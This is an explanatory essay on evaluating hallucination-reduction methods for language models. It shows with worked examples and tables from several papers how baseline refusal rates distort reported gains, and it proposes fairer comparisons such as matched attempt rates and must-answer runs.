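Most methods for reducing hallucination turn some of a model's answers into refusals. Such a method has more wrong answers to remove from a model that answers nearly everything than from one that already declines most questions. The improvement a paper reports therefore depends partly on the baseline refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses without the method.

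### One method applied to two models

Suppose a method turns 30% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones into refusals, and changes nothing else. The table applies this hypothetical method to real results from *HalluLens*. All figures except the net score are percentages.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Change | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.7 → 7.9 | −0.9 | 52.6 → 47.3 | −5.3 |
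| Wrong | 8.2 → 5.7 | −2.5 | 43.3 → 30.3 | −13.0 |
| Refused | 83.1 → 86.4 | +3.3 | 4.1 → 22.4 | +18.2 |
| Errors per attempt | 48.4 → 42.2 | −6.2 | 45.2 → 39.0 | −6.1 |
| Errors per missed question | 9.0 → 6.2 | −2.7 | 91.3 → 57.5 | −33.8 |
| F-score | 14.9 → 13.8 | −1.1 | 53.7 → 53.3 | −0.4 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 0.6 → 2.1 | +1.6 | 9.3 → 17.0 | +7.7 |

The method treats both models identically, but a paper that tested it on GPT-4o would report a 13-point drop in wrong answers, and one that tested it on Llama would report a 2.5-point drop. Errors per missed question, the rate used in AA-Omniscience, fall by 34 points for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama. Errors per attempt fall by about 6 points for both models. Both models do slightly worse on the F-score.

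The attempt rate explains the gap in wrong answers. If a model attempts a share T of the questions and gets a share h of its attempts wrong, wrong answers make up Th of all questions. A method that refuses a share u of them removes uTh, which is proportional to T. If the method also refuses a share v of the correct answers, the new error rate per attempt is

(1 − u)h / [(1 − u)h + (1 − v)(1 − h)].

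T no longer appears in the formula, so errors per attempt are the safer measure here. But the drop in that error rate still depends on h. The same method would lower an error rate of 80% by about 4 points and one of 10% by about 2. The formula also assumes that u and v are the same for both models, and for a real method they usually aren't.

### Why a cautious model gains less

A cautious model has usually already refused the questions it is least certain about, which leaves fewer wrong answers for a method to find. For example, suppose 100 questions fall into ten equal groups, and a model's chance of being right is 5% in the hardest group, 15% in the next, and so on up to 95%. One copy of the model answers everything and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Another copy has the same chances of being right but declines the four hardest groups, so it gets 42 right and 18 wrong.

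Now a method makes both copies decline every question they have less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each copy then averages 37.5 correct answers and 12.5 wrong ones. Errors per attempt fall from 50% to 25% in the bold copy and from 30% to 25% in the cautious one. The reported gain is five times as large for the bold copy, although the two copies now behave identically. The method removed 75% of the bold copy's wrong answers and 31% of the cautious copy's.

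Real models also differ widely in how often they refuse and hallucinate before any method is applied. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks replies against descriptions of the people or things they are about, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave matching replies to 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, which leaves refusal rates of about 31% and 3%. A method therefore has nearly twice as many hallucinations to remove in Gemma. *KGHaluBench* interprets the equal shares of matching replies as equally broad knowledge, but Llama may know the answers to some of the questions it refused.

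*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among ten open models on unanswerable questions. It compared how strongly each model favored starting an answer over starting a refusal, before the model had written anything. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model leaned towards answering ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. The paper's method, a small classifier that reads selected parts of the model's internal activity, cut false refusals by a factor of 2.5 overall. This average doesn't show how much of the benefit went to models that started with many errors.

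The same model's baseline refusal rate can also differ widely between papers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 31% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, far fewer than in HalluLens. On TriviaQA, it refused 5.3% in tests by Altinisik and colleagues and 1.3% in tests by Gao and colleagues, even though the second team's prompt invited refusals.

### When an instruction already does the work

A prompt alone can produce most of the possible improvement before a method is added. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combined an instruction to refuse when the evidence is insufficient with a "gate" that blocks weakly supported answers. The gate averages three signals: how well three sampled answers agree, how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

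Hintsanen tested each part on 50 questions, 10 of them answerable. The table gives the percentage on which each model hallucinated.

| Model | Neither | Gate only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

The full system lowered the hallucination rate by 30 to 46 points compared with no instruction. Compared with the instruction alone, it did not lower the rate for two models and lowered it by 2 points for the third, which is one question out of 50. Hintsanen concludes that the two parts complement each other, but on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the combined results are identical to those of the instruction alone, including the one false refusal among the ten answerable questions.

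The gate was more useful in a second test, with 100 questions and no supplied text. The instruction alone made both GPT-4o models refuse every question, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62%, and adding the gate raised this to 100%. However, the formula almost guarantees this result. Without a text, the third signal is zero, so an answer gets through only if the other two, each at most 1, add up to at least 1.35. The test also had no questions that the models were supposed to answer, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

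The same instruction can also have opposite effects on two models. Siddiqui and colleagues added the sentence "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer" as one of the baselines for their soft prompts. On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 67% to 47%. But it raised Gemma 3 12B's from 62% to 67%, and Gemma refused slightly less often. The instruction is therefore a harder baseline to beat on Llama than on Gemma.

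### Reversing a result by changing the baseline

KARL, a training method from Gao and colleagues, has two stages. The first stage rewards only correct answers on half of the training data, so that the model keeps trying to answer. The second rewards a refusal only when none of eight sampled answers to a question is right. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, they report that KARL lowered the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B by 38.6 points and that of Qwen2.5 7B by 20.3, compared with a baseline prompt that lets the models refuse. With that prompt, Llama declined 6.0% of the questions and Qwen 32.5%.

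The same paper includes two other possible baselines, ordinary fine-tuning and training that rewards only correct answers. Neither model ever refuses after either kind of training. The table shows KARL's effect relative to each baseline, in percentage points.

| Baseline | Llama: wrong | Llama: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites refusal | −38.6 | +4.0 | −20.3 | +3.3 |
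| Ordinary fine-tuning | −43.3 | +2.7 | −45.7 | −3.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | −27.0 | −13.6 | −38.8 | −10.7 |

KARL looks almost twice as effective on Llama as on Qwen when compared with the first baseline, but it removes more errors from Qwen when compared with either of the other baselines. The claim that KARL improves accuracy also depends on the baseline, since the models trained only to answer correctly got 11 to 14 more questions right per 100 than the models trained with KARL.

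KARL seems to work better on Llama than on Qwen even after allowing for the baseline, but the difference is smaller than the two headline figures suggest. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 59% with the prompt to 28% with KARL on Llama, and only from 66% to 48% on Qwen. With KARL, Llama also gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Qwen.

The starting refusal rate can also affect training. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers throughout the first stage, Llama stopped refusing. The second stage then failed to bring refusals back, because the model never produced one for the training to reward. A method like this needs a model that refuses at least occasionally.

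Gao and colleagues combine the three shares into a "Rely" score, (1 − U)(1 − F) + UT, where T, F and U are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. This score depends on the baseline too. Suppose a model refuses a very small share ε of questions that it used to answer, with a probability p of being right. The score changes by about

ε(1 − 2U − p),

so refusing raises it whenever p is below 1 − 2U. For a model that refuses 6% of questions, that threshold is 88%. For one that refuses 32.5%, it is 35%, and beyond 50% no further refusal helps. The score would therefore reward a refusal in Llama that it would penalize in Qwen, even if both models were equally likely to be right.

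Even random refusals can raise this score. The fine-tuned Llama got 40% of the questions right and 60% wrong, for a score of 40.0. If it had withheld 30% of its answers at random, it would have got 28% right and 42% wrong, for a score of 49.0. R-Tuning, an established method that trains a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, scored 49.3.

### Different gains, same result

Altinisik and colleagues train models to check their own answers. The model answers a question, then a related question that tests the same fact, and then the original again. If its two answers to the original disagree, it refuses. The training examples contain some of the model's own mistakes. To keep the model from learning to repeat them, one version of the method ignores everything in an example up to the last false answer. The results for that version on TriviaQA are in percent.

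| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before | 57.1 | 42.8 | 0.1 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | 51.7 | 10.4 | 37.9 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 62.4 | 12.7 | 24.9 | 17 |

Wrong answers fell by 32 points in Gemma and 9 in Llama. Gemma improved more because it started with twice as many wrong answers as Llama, so the larger drop doesn't show that the method suits Gemma better. After training, both models were wrong in 17% of their attempts, and Llama gave 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemma.

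The soft prompts of Siddiqui and colleagues show that a method can also do well on its main measure without increasing refusals. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Test and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Refused | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, original model | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| SimpleQA, soft prompt | 7.3 | 92.0 | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| MedHallu, original model | 22.0 | 67.3 | 10.7 | 23.2 |
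| MedHallu, soft prompt | 19.0 | 64.3 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| MedHallu, "I don't know" instruction | 15.3 | 47.3 | 37.3 | 18.9 |

On SimpleQA, the soft prompt raised the F-score even though the model made more errors and refused less. The changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they also fit the F-score's tendency to reward guessing in weak models. On MedHallu, the instruction reduced errors by 20 points and correct answers by 7. It got the lowest F-score of the three, but would have ranked first with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

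### Error curves

A researcher can separate a method's skill from its caution by plotting errors per attempt against the attempt rate. The researcher ranks a model's answers by some measure of confidence, withholds the least confident ones first, and records the error rate at each step. In the ten-group example, the error rate is 50% when the model attempts every question, 30% at 60 attempts and 25% at 50. The bold and cautious copies lie on the same curve, and the method moves them to the same point.

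*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) plots such curves for Llama 2 models, with accuracy in place of errors. It ranks TriviaQA answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Withholding the 5% most uncertain answers raised accuracy among the rest from 84.4% to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. Withholding 25% removed about 10 of the model's 15.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 15 correct ones. A curve shows this loss of correct answers, which a single accuracy figure would not.

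Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. The area mixes up knowledge and judgment, because a model that knows more has a smaller area even if it withholds answers at random. It also weights all attempt rates equally, including ones so low that nobody would use the model.

A more basic weakness is that many methods don't produce a curve. Training a model to refuse gives one attempt rate and one error rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models with three different rewards for refusing in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, and the attempt rate moved by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. A researcher can turn more of such a model's answers into refusals but can't recover the answers it refuses to give, so the curve stops at the model's own attempt rate.

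### Comparing at equal attempt rates

Zhang and colleagues account for different refusal rates by withholding the original model's least confident answers until it attempts as many questions as the trained one, and then comparing error rates. They did this for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

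The table gives the percentage of attempts that were errors, averaged over the nine combinations. R-Tuning trains the model on examples of refusals. TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning. TruthRL gives fixed rewards for correct answers, refusals and errors, while UCPO adjusts these rewards during training. The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' own method, which trains the model only to answer correctly and then withholds answers in the same way.

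| Trained method | Its own errors | Original model, answers withheld | Accuracy-trained model, answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |

When the share of questions attempted was equal, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than withholding the original model's least confident answers. Only TruthRL did better than this baseline, and accuracy training closed the gap between them.

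The result depends on how well the researcher measures confidence. With a crude measure, the average probability of the words in an answer, 59% of the original model's withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, 85% were wrong, compared with 84% among TruthRL's refusals. A researcher who used only the crude measure would conclude that TruthRL is much better at choosing what to refuse.

Matched attempt rates can also be very low, which leaves few answers to compare. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, compared two ways of choosing which questions a model should learn to refuse. One uses labels for right and wrong answers, and the other uses only the model's confidence. They found no detectable difference in any of six models. But one model, Qwen3 1.7B, attempted only 8% of the 700 test questions, or about 56, and got 29% of those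 wrong. The margin of error was about 12 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Asaria and colleagues also matched the attempt rates only approximately, and say that any remaining gap favors their own method.

Matching attempt rates is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same model. Suppose two models each attempt 50 of 100 questions. A model that can answer 80 correctly might make no errors, while one that can answer only 20 must get at least 30 wrong. Their error rates therefore aren't a fair test of how well each model judges when to answer.

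### Making the model answer

To compare methods across models, a researcher needs to know what each model would have said if it hadn't refused. The researcher can find out by making the model answer every question, as with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The next step is to calculate how often the finished system refuses the questions the model got wrong in that run, and how often it refuses the ones the model got right. In the ten-group example, the bold and cautious copies both refuse 75% of the questions they got wrong and 25% of those they got right, so their different baselines don't affect the comparison.

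The weakness of telling models to answer is that the instruction may change more than how often they refuse. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, for example, o4-mini got slightly fewer questions right when told to guess. A model can also refuse despite the instruction, or guess correctly by luck.

Whether a model "can answer" a question also depends on how many tries it gets. In KARL's training, the number of sampled answers determines which questions count as answerable. Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly after training with eight samples but only 32.2% with four, because the training wrongly treated more questions as beyond its ability. A test that labels questions after a single try has the same problem.

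### False refusals on questions the model can answer

HalluLens counts every refusal on a real subject as a false refusal. Setiawan (2026) uses a stricter definition in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. Setiawan tested three small models on questions with supporting, missing or misleading passages, and counted a refusal as false only if the question was in the model's "capability set", the questions it answered correctly when given good passages and a prompt that told it to refuse if the passages were insufficient.

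This avoids penalizing a model for declining questions it can't answer, and it directly measures a method's downside. One system compared the model's answer with one it gave without the passages, and refused if the two conflicted. It cut the share of misleading questions answered from 42% to 13%, but also refused half of the capability set when the passages were good.

However, the prompt used to build the set matters. When the prompt was changed to mention refusing, the model refused 378 questions it had previously answered, although the passages were good. Of those earlier answers, 54% had been wrong and 46%, or about 173, had been correct. None of the 173 counts as a false refusal, because the model refused those questions in the run that defined the set. The new prompt's false refusal rate is therefore zero by construction, as Setiawan notes. Building the set from a run in which the model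 must answer would avoid this.

Setiawan also tries a simpler correction, dividing each model's answer rate with misleading passages by its answer rate with good ones. Phi-4-mini had seemed the most careful of the three models with misleading passages, but it also answered less often with good ones. After the correction, Phi and Qwen2.5 7B were at 48% to 49%, and Llama 3.1 8B was at 51%, so most of Phi's apparent advantage came from answering less in general. The correction is rough because it doesn't account for which questions each model declined.

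### Hallucination F1

Altinisik and colleagues propose a single score for the same purpose. Let C be the number of correct answers after training, X the number of wrong ones, and R⁻ the number of unnecessary refusals. Then

- precision = C / (C + X)
- recall = C / (C + R⁻)

and Hallucination F1 is their harmonic mean. Nobody can observe R⁻ directly, so they estimate it by counting the questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained model refuses.

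The estimate treats every refusal by the original model as justified. This has little effect on the score of Gemma 3 4B, which refused 0.1% of the questions, but it could inflate the score of Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 15.2%. After training, Llama scores 86.8 and Gemma 84.1. If Llama could have answered a third of the questions it originally refused, and the trained version still refuses them all, its recall would fall from 91% to 85% and its score to about 84, level with Gemma's.

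The assumption fails badly for a very cautious model. In the worked example at the start of this section, Llama 3.1 8B would score 70 and GPT-4o 73, although Llama gives 8 correct answers per 100 questions and GPT-4o gives 47. The score leaves out the 83% of questions that Llama refused from the beginning. Altinisik and colleagues recommend the score for comparing methods on the same model, where it works reasonably well.

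### Counting how each answer changed

Totals can hide changes that cancel out. In Llama 3.2 3B, the self-checking method lowered correct answers by only 1.1 points, from 63.5% to 62.4%. But training turned correct answers into refusals on 6.3% of all questions, so it must also have turned wrong answers or refusals into correct answers on at least 5.2%. A paper can show this by counting how many correct answers, wrong answers and refusals before training became correct, wrong or refused after it.

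Zhang and colleagues use such counts to find out why a method has fewer errors. They start from a model that answers everything. If it gets a share r₀ wrong, and the finished system attempts a share T, the new error rate per attempt is

r₀/T − G − D(1 − T)/T.

G measures how much a method improves the model's answers. It is the number of wrong answers that became correct minus the number of correct answers that became wrong, divided by the number of attempts. D measures how well the model chooses which questions to refuse, and is the share of refused questions that the original model had got wrong.

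For example, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. One method makes it refuse 40 questions, including 32 it had got wrong, and reduces the errors among the other 60 from 18 to 14, or 23%. Another method also makes it refuse 40, including 34 it had got wrong, but corrects none of the other answers. That leaves 16 errors in 60 attempts, or 27%. The first method has the lower error rate, even though the second is better at choosing what to refuse.

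Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with TruthRL. On average, TruthRL's G was about 5 points, but its D was no better than the original model's with semantic entropy. Its advantage came from better answers, which ordinary training for accuracy can also produce.

These counts require results for every question, which few papers publish. They also include random changes, since a model that samples its answers can reply differently each time. In Hintsanen's test without supplied text, GPT-4o mini refused 100% of the questions with the instruction alone and 98% with the gate added, although a gate can only block more answers. Running the original model twice would show how many answers change when no method is applied.

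### What a methods paper could report

A short table can cover most of these problems. The numbers below are invented results per 100 questions. The last column counts refusals among the 44 questions that the original model gets right when it must answer.

| Run | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Errors per attempt | Refused, of the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, usual prompt | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 4 |
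| Original model, told to refuse if unsure | 37 | 28 | 35 | 43% | 7 |
| Original model, must answer | 44 | 56 | 0 | 56% | 0 |
| Original model, least confident answers withheld | 38 | 22 | 40 | 37% | 6 |
| With the method, usual prompt | 39 | 21 | 40 | 35% | 7 |
| With the method, must answer | 46 | 54 | 0 | 54% | 0 |

The method removes 1 wrong answer compared with the original model at the same attempt rate, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 test questions. Compared with a plain instruction to refuse, it removes 7. A paper that reported only the two runs with the usual prompt would show 19 fewer wrong answers.

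One more line would show how answers changed between the original model's must-answer run and the method's run with the usual prompt. Of the 44 correct answers, 37 stayed correct and 7 became refusals. Of the 56 wrong ones, 2 became correct, 21 stayed wrong and 33 became refusals. The method is slightly worse than simple withholding at choosing what to refuse, but offsets this by answering two more questions correctly. A paper should also print the exact prompts and name the grader. If it claims that users can adjust the model's caution, it should test at several stated penalties.
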